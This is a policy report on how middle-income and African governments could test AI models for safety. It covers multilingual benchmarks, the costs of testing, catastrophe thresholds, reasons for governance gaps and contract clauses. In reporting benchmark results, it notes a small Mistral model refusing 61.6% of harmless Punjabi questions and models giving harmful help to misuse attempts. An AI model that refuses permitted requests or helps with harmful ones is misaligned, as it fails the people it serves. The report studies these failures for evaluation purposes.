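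That figure sounds worse than it is. If each of the 12 answers independently had an 84% chance of getting the expected label, all 12 would get it for only about 12% of prompts. A switch from "safe" to "refusal" also counts as a disagreement, even when both answers are acceptable. Two other results are more useful to a buyer: 18.7% of all answers were unsafe, and one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi. The models are now old, so an Indian ministry should reuse the questions but not the scores.

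Some weaknesses are the same in Portuguese and English. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) found that, in both languages, models protected disabled and elderly people from abuse less reliably than Black and LGBTQIA+ people. A Brazilian team could therefore treat that problem as known and spend its time on questions that only Brazilians would think of.

### The network's joint tests

The international evaluation network has run three joint exercises, the first two in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Korea AISI reports that the models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and that the lessons concerned subjective grading, imperfect translation and the limits of automated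 scoring.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which teams tested AI agents in nine languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Telugu. The teams gave two agents 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their judgements. In a separate part of the exercise, the teams tested agents' hacking skills.

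Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks. The others came from public English-language collections, so the exercise tested language much more than local knowledge. The agents also used simulated tools, which kept the test safe but left out real conditions such as a dropped connection. The network wanted to improve its methods and did not name the models, so a ministry in Nairobi can use the method but can't use the results to choose a product.

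Buyers should also ask what a developer means by testing in many languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, warns that readers tend to assume the tests in other languages were as rigorous as the English ones. A ministry could ask how many Hausa questions the developer used and whether a Hausa speaker wrote them.

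### Local knowledge

TukaBench also tested whether local detail matters separately from language. It replaced the Western details in 100 harmful requests with African ones, such as the names of local exams, and gave both versions to the models in English and seven African languages. The table shows how often four models gave harmful help. The African figures are averages of the results for each language.

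| Model | English, Western details | English, African details | African languages, Western details | African languages, African details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 12% | 19% | 20% |

The local details made more difference than the language for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, while for DeepSeek 3.2 the change of language alone accounted for most of the worsening in results. A government that only translated an English test would therefore miss much of the problem with the first two models. The comparison isn't perfect, because the adapted requests were often more detailed than the originals, and with 100 requests a difference of two or three points means little.

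The evidence from *UbuntuGuard*, a test of safety filters, points more towards language. A safety filter is a model that reads a conversation and flags answers that break a set of rules. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, 2026) started with questions from a Google project involving 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers tested how well 15 models could tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

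A filter's F1 score falls when it misses violations or raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. DeepSeek 3.1's F1 score was 98.4 when the rules and the conversation were both in English, 83.1 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 80.6 when both were. A large OpenAI model built for filtering scored 95.1, 81.5 and 52.0 in the same three conditions.

The English conversations already dealt with African situations, and the rules supplied the local knowledge, so the drop must come mainly from language, including errors in the machine translation. For four of the ten languages, one native speaker checked 20 samples; for the others, the team relied on an automatic quality score. The larger models did better with the rules in English, so a ministry buying a filter should test it with English rules before paying to translate them.

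*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a local problem that nobody has pointed out. It used 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, with a taboo or legal risk hidden in the details. In a Turkish example, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Ten leading models noticed 69.5% of the problems in the American requests, 52.9% in the Indonesian ones and 37.7% in the Indian ones.

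Across the ten countries, the models recognised 83.2% of such problems when asked about them directly, but 49.9% when the problem was hidden. They often had the knowledge but didn't apply it. For countries with non-European languages, the models noticed more when the request was in English, so someone planning a wedding in Hindi might get worse advice than someone planning the same wedding in English.

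In a separate test of deliberate misuse, the choice of model mattered far more than the country. Attempts succeeded 42.2% of the time for India and 34.5% for the United States. Averaged over the ten countries, the rate was 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. A ministry with money for only one test should probably compare two or three products rather than study one in depth.

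A competition can find failures that a small team would not think of. GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, used one to build its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The competition's 320 entrants, all members of an online community for data scientists called Zindi, submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers removed duplicates, used several models to score the rest, and kept only the attempts that caused a failure again under controlled conditions. That left 4,216 tests, a third of them in Swahili and a fifth in Hausa.

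About one submission in ten was kept, but that doesn't mean models failed one test in ten, because many of the other submissions were duplicates or badly documented. GSMA's announcement gives no failure rates by model or language. The collection is most useful for checking whether a new model still has known faults. About 325 of the tests concern unsafe medical advice, and a health ministry could run these in an afternoon. A model that passes them all has avoided mistakes other models made, but it could still make new ones.

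### Whether newer models close the gap

A country could save money by waiting for the next generation of models if those models will speak Hausa as well as English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for waiting. The researchers wrote harmless and harmful requests about the same local situations in English and ten African languages, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score ten models' answers out of 100. The table shows four of the models.

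| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the safety gap has almost closed. The judge came from the same model family, which may have inflated the result, but other models show the same trend. In TukaBench, GPT-4o gave harmful help in 23.5% of cases in the African languages, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 9.3%. Waiting for newer models is a reasonable plan for a ministry that can afford the best model and needs it mainly to refuse dangerous requests in a widely spoken language.

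Many ministries will buy cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave harmful help in 13.9% of cases in English and 32.6% in the African languages, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in the African languages than in English. In AfriGuard, the smaller models that a hospital could run on its own machines had some of the widest gaps. Even GPT-5.6 Luna lost nearly 13 points on language quality, and an unclear sentence about a drug dose can hurt someone even when the model answers the question and breaks no rule.

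Models can also become more dangerous for a while as they get better at understanding a language. On requests written for African settings and translated into Amharic, Grok 4.3 gave far fewer irrelevant replies than Grok 3, but it gave harmful help more often (18.4% of the time, up from 13.1%). It understood more of the requests, including more of the harmful ones. A country that had tested Grok 3 therefore could not assume that its successor would be safer in every respect.

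A model can also improve in Amharic without getting better at identifying local dangers that the user hasn't mentioned. As the language gap narrows, a testing team should spend less on translating English tests and more on local questions and on trials in the places where people will use the product.

### Infrastructure and severe harm

None of these benchmarks measures the effect of a clinic's power supply or staffing. Such effects are central to the argument in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization says universal health coverage requires 4.45. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring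 AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice in one case out of 100. In a well-staffed clinic where a nurse catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, one patient in 1,000 gets dangerous advice that nobody corrects. In a clinic where the nurse has time to catch only half of them, five in 1,000 do. A laboratory test would miss this fivefold difference in risk because the tool would get the same score for both clinics.

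Ireri and colleagues worry most about errors that spread from one weak system to another, for example when a power cut also cuts the connection that staff need to overrule an AI agent. They give no measured case of this. Their argument is a good reason to look for such failures, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

To decide which risks deserve this attention, they count harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or hundreds within weeks, or if it costs a country 5% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to thousands of deaths, but their economic threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars.

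An economic threshold for catastrophe set at 5% of GDP would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya, whose GDP is about $130 billion, and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, whose GDP is $822 million. Under the developers' definition, an AI failure that destroyed a year of Kenya's output might not count as a catastrophe on economic grounds. California's $1 billion threshold is lower than the one proposed for Kenya but exceeds São Tomé and Príncipe's entire GDP.

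The 5% rule works less well for large countries. The UK's threshold would be $180 billion, and India's would be roughly similar because its economy is about the same size. An AI failure that cost one Indian state $50 billion would fall far below that threshold, although it could ruin the state. A large country could solve this by applying the percentage to each state or province.

The threshold is part of a taxonomy that also describes how the harm comes about. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the extent of contact between them. For example, an update might make a dosing tool recommend too much of a malaria drug for small children. The update is the hazard, the lack of pharmacists to check the dose is the vulnerability, and exposure depends on how many clinics use the tool.

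Ireri and colleagues illustrate the same idea with the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but failed in Africa, where health services were weaker and more people lived with the disease.

To fall in this category, the harm must also be sudden, and it must not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. If the dosing tool gravely injured 3,000 children in three months, the harm would qualify. The same number of injuries over ten years would be a serious problem for the health ministry, but the taxonomy does not cover slow harms, which are left to other methods.

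The condition about frontier AI may be too strict. If AI-written propaganda raised the death toll of a massacre from 2,000 to 3,000, the event would have passed the threshold without it, so the extra 1,000 deaths might not count. The paper also acknowledges that its approach does not cover entirely new kinds of harm.

### Methods for states with few resources

Before testing a model, a team has to decide which disasters to test for. Ireri and colleagues match established methods to five conditions common in African countries.

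| Condition | Method | What a small team would do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting, with scenario planning | Study similar past failures, adjust for what AI changes, and go deeper only on risks that could reach the threshold |
| Few people online | Scenario planning | Trace how AI could affect people who never use it, for instance through radio or text messages |
| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | Ask AI specialists what a model can do, and local doctors or engineers what would follow |
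| Weak state institutions | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who is supposed to stop an error, and what happens if they can't |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods to see how AI could inflame existing tensions |

The first and third methods look the most practical, because three people with a library and a telephone could begin next week. System-theoretic process analysis, as the paper acknowledges, takes a lot of time and requires detailed knowledge of the system, so a weak state may struggle to do it. Such a state could start with a single service, like a city's blood supply.

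Explaining misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, requires less local theory. Ireri and colleagues divide its sources into the mathematics of training, the model's design and the data. The mathematics is the same everywhere, and African developers use the same designs as everyone else. The data differ, but they belong to the same broad range of human behaviour. Unfamiliar conditions in Africa may therefore expose a hidden fault, but the same kind of fault could also appear in London.

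The step about data is the least certain, because different data could make a familiar type of fault far more common, and a hospital cares how often faults happen. Still, the conclusion helps a small team decide what to do, which is to run other people's misalignment tests under local conditions and report the findings to the developer. The developer has a reason to listen because customers elsewhere may face the same fault.

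### A tiered pipeline and its cost

Ireri and colleagues recommend testing in tiers, using cheap models for most of the work and more expensive ones only for the difficult cases. A team can divide work among people in the same way. For example, a health ministry that wants to test a chatbot for pregnant women in English and three African languages could use Inspect, a free testing toolkit from the UK institute.

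The estimate below uses invented but plausible wages of $10 an hour for native speakers and $25 for clinicians. AI companies charge for text by the token, which is often part of a word. The estimate prices all text at $10 per million tokens, the lowest price Ireri and colleagues give for output from leading models.

| Stage | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Clinicians write 2,000 questions (167 hours), and native speakers correct the machine translations (300 hours) | $7,200 |
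| Automated test | The chatbot gives 8,000 answers and two models judge each one, using 32 million tokens, doubled to allow for failed runs | $640 |
| Native speakers | Two people read each of 1,200 suspicious answers and 340 random others, at four minutes an answer | $2,100 |
| Clinicians | Two clinicians judge the 300 most worrying answers, at ten minutes each | $2,500 |
| Clinic trial | Staff try the chatbot in two clinics, including during a power cut, for 40 working days in total at $100 a day | $4,000 |
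| Engineer | One person runs everything for two months | $6,000 |
| Total | | $22,440 |

If two clinicians read all 8,000 answers, their time alone would cost about $67,000. Running the models accounts for only 3% of the total. Ireri and colleagues estimate that 50 million output tokens would cost $6,000 a month, but at their price of $10 per million tokens, the cost is $500. They estimate that machines to run one of the largest open-weight models would cost $40,000 or more to buy, so a ministry that runs a few tests a year should rent them.

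The automated judge is the weakest part. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of native speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Readers check the 340 random answers to catch dangerous ones that the judges wrongly passed. If they find none, the true rate of dangerous answers among the 6,800 that passed is probably below 0.9%, which could still mean about 60 dangerous answers. If they find several in one language, the ministry should have people read all 2,000 answers in that language, for about $2,700.

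When the developer changes the model, the ministry can reuse the questions. A repeat test with two weeks of the engineer's time and no new clinic trial would cost about $6,700. Testing two updates a year would therefore cost more than half as much as the original test, and the ministry should budget for this before it signs the contract.

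## Why the gaps exist

A health ministry could test a chatbot in four languages for about $22,000, and an online form for reporting AI failures would cost less. All ten governments could afford both, yet few are known to have assigned anyone to either task. Researchers and officials have offered six explanations for the gaps, each of which implies that they should appear in different places.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect if it is right |
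|---|---|
| Scarce money and staff | Poorer countries do less, and expensive work such as testing suffers most |
| A wish to catch up | Even governments with money spend it on chips and skills before safety |
| No authority over foreign developers | Rules cover local suppliers but not the makers of the leading models |
| Shared templates | Countries that worked from the same text leave out the same things |
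| Influence of technology companies | Provisions weaken or disappear where companies object to them |
| A different idea of safety | Plans are weak on weapons and loss of control but firm on rights, jobs and inclusion |

### Money, staff and the wish to catch up

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report, argues that developing countries struggle with the cost of research and infrastructure. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh link uneven progress in red teaming and safety research to the need for specialist teams, tools and steady investment. Across the 24 countries they assessed, 51% of the scores for institutions were in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and testing. This difference fits the view that limited resources hold countries back, because setting up a committee costs less than setting up a laboratory.

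Income explains the gaps less well. The upper-middle-income group and the poorer group were about equally prepared overall, although China and India weigh heavily in those averages. High-income countries also have large gaps. At least eight of the 13 missed the top tiers for deployment control, and at least seven missed them for incident reporting.

Governments also did not do the cheaper work first. More countries did well on safety research than on incident reporting, although a reporting form and a few staff cost far less than a research programme. The strict requirement for a published case explains part of this difference, but a government short of money would still have good reason to start with incident reporting.

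A wish to catch up would explain why governments that have money spend so little of it on safety. Iluobe and Selvan call this the "catch-up imperative" and open their paper with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* likewise describes developing countries as prioritizing access, skills and local uses.

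India's budget is the best evidence for this view. The government could double its five-year safety allocation by moving less than half of 1% of the money it set aside for computing power, so the small safety budget reflects its priorities more than a lack of money. A shortage of skilled people could still hold India back, because training testers takes longer than ordering chips.

Nearly every government wants to catch up, so that wish can't explain why neighbouring countries differ. The African plans all stress development but differ widely on safety. Ghana's and Senegal's plans are both enthusiastic in tone, and both countries have few data centres, yet Ghana's plan got "medium-high" for safety and Senegal's got "low". Ethiopia's plan also got "medium-high".

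### Foreign developers, borrowed texts and lobbying

Most middle-income countries depend on AI systems that companies designed for other places. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that other countries have to follow in practice. A ministry without authority over these companies might sensibly regulate the local supplier instead, which is roughly what Viet Nam and India have done. Brazil's Senate voted for duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but Brazil has a large market to bargain with. Even Brazil can't count on help from the developers' home governments. Senado Notícias reported that the American and Chinese presidents ruled out regulating AI at their meeting in late September.

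Governments' lack of authority over foreign companies explains the weak rules on frontier models better than it explains the other gaps. A government can collect reports from its own hospitals or write an emergency plan without a foreign company's consent. Lack of authority doesn't rule out testing either, since the UK institute also relies on companies' cooperation.

The effect of templates depends on which text the drafters use. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", the spread of European Union rules to other countries, and report critics' doubts that governments with fewer enforcement staff can make those rules work. But the EU's AI law requires assessments of high-risk systems. Viet Nam's risk classes and conformity assessments resemble those in the EU law, so borrowing may have strengthened Viet Nam's provisions. A drafter who relied only on UNESCO's ethical principles would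 find much less about who should run a test.

Some drafters left out testing even though they weren't following any template closely. In December 2024, four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. One requires risk assessment and sets penalties, but it doesn't sort risks into levels as the EU does. It also leaves out sustainability and inclusive growth, which are in the OECD's AI principles. Okolo and Raji conclude that it lacks the technical specifications needed to put its ethical standards into effect. A 2023 Kenyan bill would create a society for robotics and AI and introduce licences, but critics say it has no effective means of enforcement. In both cases, a shortage of technical expertise seems more likely to explain the gaps than a faulty template.

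That shortage could also give companies influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, often at the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The argument isn't specific to middle-income countries, but it should apply more strongly to a ministry that has no testers.

Brazil has the clearest record of lobbying. Companies campaigned hard against an online platform bill known as the "Fake News" bill. Google put a banner against it on its Brazilian home page, and Congress shelved the bill in 2024. *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025), by the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública, reconstructs the campaign. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech's Proxy War Against Brazil's New Platform Accountability Rules* reports that an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Google later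 criticised government platform decrees in an open letter. In *U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil's Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that another platform bill could discourage investment.

Companies behaved differently on the AI bill than on those measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. Many of the senators' amendments concerned copyright and would have let developers train models on online content without paying. 1619 Education reports that the Senate's president rejected every amendment and the attempts to delay the vote. The proposal to keep internet applications out of the high-risk class would have reduced assessment, but it also failed.

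So companies can help stop a law in a large middle-income country, but there is little evidence that they removed testing from this one. They may have more success in the Chamber of Deputies, where much of the bargaining happens in private.

### Orembo's argument about what safety means

Some governments may omit frontier risk because they have other dangers in mind. Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues this in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system on people who can't easily challenge it.

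Orembo gives examples of harms that ordinary products could cause even if the models behind them passed every frontier test. A credit-scoring system shuts informal workers out of loans. A welfare system stops payments and offers no appeal. A digital identity scheme leaves citizens no real way to refuse. A medical translation tool fails in a language that nobody tested, and Orembo cites a finding by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

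The institutions around an AI system matter as much as the system itself. Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that its lending software rejects too many market traders. In a country with working courts, a well-staffed data protection authority and an active press, somebody can use the report to force a change. In a country without them, the report may have no effect. Orembo argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume these institutions exist.

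At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the safety session was about making national frameworks compatible, which left little room to discuss what they should protect people from. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

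Orembo accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention. Her critics would say this is not enough, because severe risks affect every country. An epidemic started in Europe with an AI model's help could reach Nairobi within days, and Kenya's courts could do nothing about it. Segun and colleagues write that African countries share the risks of AI and that some risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries. Iluobe and Selvan add that structural risks cross borders and are hard to deal with once they emerge.

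The two sides are closer than they look, because if weak institutions make a faulty welfare system more harmful, they do the same for a cyberattack on a hospital. They disagree about slow damage. Ireri and colleagues' threshold for severe harm excludes a loss that builds up over ten years, while Orembo thinks such losses can be existential for the people who suffer them.

She is right that a test for weapons knowledge won't detect an unfair loan refusal. Her title slightly overstates the problem, since the international evaluation network has tested agents in Swahili. But Kenya wrote few of the tasks, which supports her complaint about who supplies the evidence.

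The African Union's strategy reflects a similar idea of safety. According to Okolo and Raji, the strategy sorts AI risks into four groups: environmental harm; system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection; structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. None of the four centres on weapons or loss of control.

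This idea of safety does not explain all the gaps, because governments often lack firm arrangements even for the harms they do care about. Most of the core countries have no known duty to test lending or welfare software, though Viet Nam has firm arrangements for some welfare software. African governments have put few of their ethics frameworks into practice. The harms Orembo describes need testers and incident reports as much as frontier harms do.

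The visibility of harms probably also matters. Iluobe and Selvan point out that deepfakes and biased decisions have identifiable victims, sometimes including politicians, and fit rules that regulators already know how to apply. Startupi reported that Brazil's AI bill stalled, while companies had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict demands for the 2026 elections.

### The Fudan typology

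A government's means and aims both shape what its AI plan leaves out. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) classify countries by both. They judge means by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and aims by strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. The table gives each core country's rank among 195 economies in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, one of the measures they use.

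| Type | Means and aims | Core countries, with readiness rank |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium capability; AI as a tool for farming, health and public services | Kenya (68), Nigeria (70) |
| Rule-balancing | Medium capability; flexible regional guidance | Malaysia (38), Viet Nam (45), Indonesia (46) |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high capability; own rules, computing power and models | Brazil (22), India (27), Egypt (52), South Africa (65), Mexico (77) |
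| External-embedding | Weak capability; rules copied from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | None |

According to the typology, two governments can neglect the same work for different reasons. Kenya and Nigeria treat AI policy as part of development policy, and Cai and Guan think such countries fear that costly compliance rules would hold back local firms. India has more money and wants its own chips and models. A grant for testing might therefore change more in Kenya than in India.

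Copying from a template is also a weaker explanation for the gaps, at least in these ten countries. Cai and Guan expect wholesale copying mainly by countries with weak institutions, such as small island states, and they put none of the core countries in that group. Countries with stronger institutions can pick from several models, as South Africa's drafters did.

Some placements are hard to defend. Mexico is in the medium-high capability group but ranks below Kenya and Nigeria on readiness, although it does better on innovation and has more data centres. Viet Nam is in a group known for soft law, or non-binding guidance, yet it has the firmest legal duties of the countries compared so far. Cai and Guan's framework has a place for developing countries that accept compliance rules in return for market access and legitimacy, and Viet Nam's law seems to fit there.

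A deeper problem with treating the types as causes is that Cai and Guan classify a country partly by its draft laws and budgets. It would therefore be circular to say that India spends little on testing because it is a sovereignty-shaping state. It is safer to read the types as Cai and Guan present them, as policy positions at a particular moment.

### Similar countries with different provisions

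Viet Nam's AI law created duties to assess systems and report serious incidents, while Indonesia appears to have no comparable law in force. Income, dependence on foreign developers and ASEAN's voluntary guides can't account for that difference. The two countries rank one place apart on readiness, buy most of their leading models from abroad and can both use the guides as ASEAN members. Viet Nam was still in the income group below Indonesia's when it adopted its law.

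Brazil's case suggests that part of what looks like a lack of interest in safety may be slow legislation, which is not among the six causes. Brazil ranks well above Viet Nam on readiness, and its Senate approved the AI bill exactly one year before Viet Nam's assembly adopted its law. But the Brazilian bill still needs a second chamber's agreement, while Viet Nam has a single chamber and one ruling party.

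Kenya and Nigeria are both lower-middle-income countries with almost equal readiness, but they are ahead in different areas. Nigeria's plan has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya has a seat in the international evaluation network. A general shortage of money or staff would not explain this difference. Individual drafters and diplomats may matter a great deal in governments where only a few people work on AI.

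Language may explain some of the African ratings. Of the six plans that Iluobe and Selvan rated "low" for safety, four come from Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Senegal, where French is widely used in government. Cai and Guan note that French-speaking Africa is less visible in the global debate on AI, so the people who drafted its plans may have had less contact with safety research, which is mostly written in English. The ratings may also be inaccurate, since the researchers had trouble with languages and translation when they collected speeches. Language can't be the only explanation, because Morocco, where French is also common in government, was rated "high".

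Even these comparisons leave three pairs of explanations tangled together:

- **Scarce staff and the wish to catch up.** Either could leave a safety institute without testers. India's budget shows that money was available, but not whether qualified people were.
- **Templates and a different idea of safety.** If Kenya's drafters wrote little about loss of control, they may have followed the African Union's text or agreed with it.
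- **Lack of authority and company influence.** A rule that covers only local suppliers could come from a realistic official or a successful lobbyist.

### Whether leaving tests out is rational

A government may also leave out frontier tests because it has correctly judged that they aren't worth the money. Iluobe and Selvan describe the view that AI safety is a luxury good, which a country buys once it has met more basic needs. They quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who argued that Africa shouldn't even discuss AI while people lack electricity.

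A test is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous ability that its safeguards fail to contain, and that testers in London find 90% of these. They then miss one model in 100. A small state that repeated the same tests would tend to miss the same models, so it might catch a tenth of the remaining cases, or one model in 1,000. It couldn't stop the release, though it could decline to buy the model. The government might save more lives by spending the money on nurses.

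One reply is that test results from London may not carry over to other languages and clinics, as several studies of African languages have found. This is a good reason for countries to run different tests of their own, but a weaker reason to repeat the tests for weapons knowledge, since an attacker can write to the model in English.

The results may also stay private. Orembo notes that states outside the network of safety institutes depend on evidence produced elsewhere. If an institute in London finds a fault and the developer fixes it, a buyer in Accra benefits without hearing about it. But if the developer doesn't fix it and the report is confidential, the buyer won't know to ask about the fault.

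Finally, a state that relies on other countries for AI models or testing can lose that support. US export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June, and the Trump administration had earlier changed the priorities of the US testing institute. Foreign governments had no say in either decision. They may also find it hard to change course later because, as Iluobe and Selvan argue, contracts and infrastructure are difficult to undo.

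The case for omission applies only to work that someone else is already doing well. It still wouldn't be sensible for Kenya to build a copy of the British institute, but nobody in Britain will take a report from a nurse in Kisumu or decide who may disconnect Kenya's power grid during an attack.

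## What these states could do

A state without a leading AI developer can still set test conditions when its agencies buy AI, write tests for its own languages and clinics, pool staff with its neighbours, exchange reports of failures, and use votes and summits to shape international rules. Each of these costs far less than building a copy of the British institute. A small government can't start all five at once, so it has to decide which to do first.

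### Two sets of proposals

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends five strategies to developing economies. "Assurance" means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Dias drew partly on interviews with 20 people who do this work in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The last column of the table adds the smallest version of each strategy that would still be useful.

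| Strategy | What a government would do | Smallest useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to check | Assess the country's AI risks and list the qualities to test, with human rights as the basis | A two-page list of the ten public AI systems that could hurt the most people |
| Choose how to check it | Match each quality to a method, such as red teaming, an audit or certification | One test for the first system on the list |
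| Build capacity | Train officials and testers, and find computing power, test data and funding | One engineer, and money to hire native speakers by the day |
| Set criteria | Adopt laws, non-binding guidance or technical standards | Pass marks in a purchase contract |
| Cooperate | Work with richer countries, other developing countries and the United Nations | A neighbour's test questions, adapted and reused |

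The order of the strategies suits a large government, but a small team could spend its whole first year on the first one. A full risk assessment involves sociologists, historians and affected communities, and Dias warns that mapping risks and building tests can take several months or more. Where resources are scarce, Dias would begin with critical uses such as health care, energy and finance, and with checks on how organisations manage AI. Those checks take few resources, but they wouldn't show whether a chatbot gives bad advice, so a health ministry should test the chatbot first.

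In *South-South AI Collaboration*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sharma and Munga (2026) recommend that developing countries work together by building on existing programmes, such as India's subsidised pool of processors, instead of inventing new frameworks. They propose working groups that each take on one narrow problem, have a deadline and draw their members from countries already running projects. They also want governments to commit their own money before outside partners add to it.

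Most of their examples concern building AI. One proposed group would link computing centres in India, Brazil and southern Africa and write shared guidance on buying computing power. In another, regulators from several countries would try out risk-based rules together. A group on testing could follow the same pattern. For example, six countries might agree to write 1,000 questions for testing maternal health chatbots within a year.

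Earlier cooperation of this kind had mixed results. From the 1970s Brazil shared farming methods from its savannah with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Harvests improved in some regions, but in some cases the methods damaged the soil and strained water supplies, and people in Mozambique and Zambia had to adapt them. India's network for remote teaching and medicine in Africa suffered delays and confusion over who was responsible. A test set made for one country could be just as poorly suited to another. Brazilian questions about pregnancy would be in the right language for Mozambique, but they might assume an ambulance service that a Mozambican village doesn't have.

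### Test conditions in public contracts

Even without an AI law, a ministry can usually refuse to buy an AI product that fails its test. It can write the test into the call for bids, and any company that wants the contract must accept it. The ministry needs a lawyer, someone to run the test, and pass marks set before the bids arrive.

Several examples support this. Rwanda's national AI policy suggests purchasing guidelines for trustworthy AI, according to Segun and colleagues. The research network launched in New Delhi in February 2026 planned to write guidance for public buyers. India already uses public money to set terms for computing power. Sharma and Munga explain that private companies own the processors and compete for contracts, while the government decides who may use them and at what price.

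An invented clause for a health chatbot might read as follows.

> At least 60 days before patients use the product, the supplier will give the ministry's testers the complete product, including its instructions, filters and data. The testers will try it on cases the supplier has not seen, in every language the service offers. Nobody may put the product into service until it reaches the pass marks in Annex A in each language. The supplier will give 30 days' notice before the AI model inside the product changes, or same-day notice for an urgent security fix. The ministry may repeat the test after any change and suspend the product if it fails. The supplier will report any failure of the product, in any country, that harmed someone or nearly did, within three working days of learning of it. The ministry may publish the test results and share them with other public buyers after giving the supplier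 14 days to correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. If the supplier breaks these terms, the ministry may stop paying and end the contract. For up to 90 days afterwards, the supplier will help the ministry move to another product.

A local company that builds the chatbot on a foreign model could accept most of these terms, because it controls the finished product and wants the sale. It would struggle with the third, because it can't promise 30 days' notice of a change that the foreign developer announces only a week ahead. The table gives reasoned guesses about who would agree to which terms.

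| Term | Local supplier | Foreign developer, one small buyer | Foreign developer, a bloc of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the finished product | Yes, especially if the ministry pays | Yes, within its normal rules of use | Yes, perhaps with technical help |
| Notice of a model change | Only as much as the developer gives it | The same notice as every other customer | Perhaps longer notice, or longer access to the old version |
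| Reports of failures abroad | Yes, for its own product | Probably not | Perhaps, as a summary without customers' names |
| Publication of results | Reluctantly | Perhaps, after a review | Probably, after a review |

Small buyers struggle to get special terms because changing a contract can cost the developer more than it earns from them. Suppose a ministry's contract brings a foreign developer $20,000 in profit a year, and changing the standard contract would take $50,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time. The developer would refuse. If 15 such ministries asked for the same change, the profit at stake would be $300,000 a year, while the cost would hardly rise. The ministries would only have to use the same wording, which is much easier for governments to arrange than a joint purchase.

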